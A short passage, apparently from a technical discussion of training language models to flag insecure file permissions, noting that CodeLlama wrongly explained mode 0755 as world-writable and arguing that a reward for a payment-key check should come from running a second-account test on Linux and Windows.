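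GenSIaC leaves out insecure file permissions because GLITCH does not detect them. But Li and colleagues give an example in which CodeLlama, before the extra training, flagged a folder with mode 0755, and they present this as a weakness that existing scanners overlook. CodeLlama's explanation, that any user could read and write to the folder, was wrong because mode 0755 lets only the owner write. Training on warnings like this one would teach the mistake to the next model.

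For the invoicing app's payment key, the reward would have to come from running the second-account test on both Linux and Windows. A reward based on the text of the code would not be enough, because the same line is safe on Linux but may not be safe on Windows.
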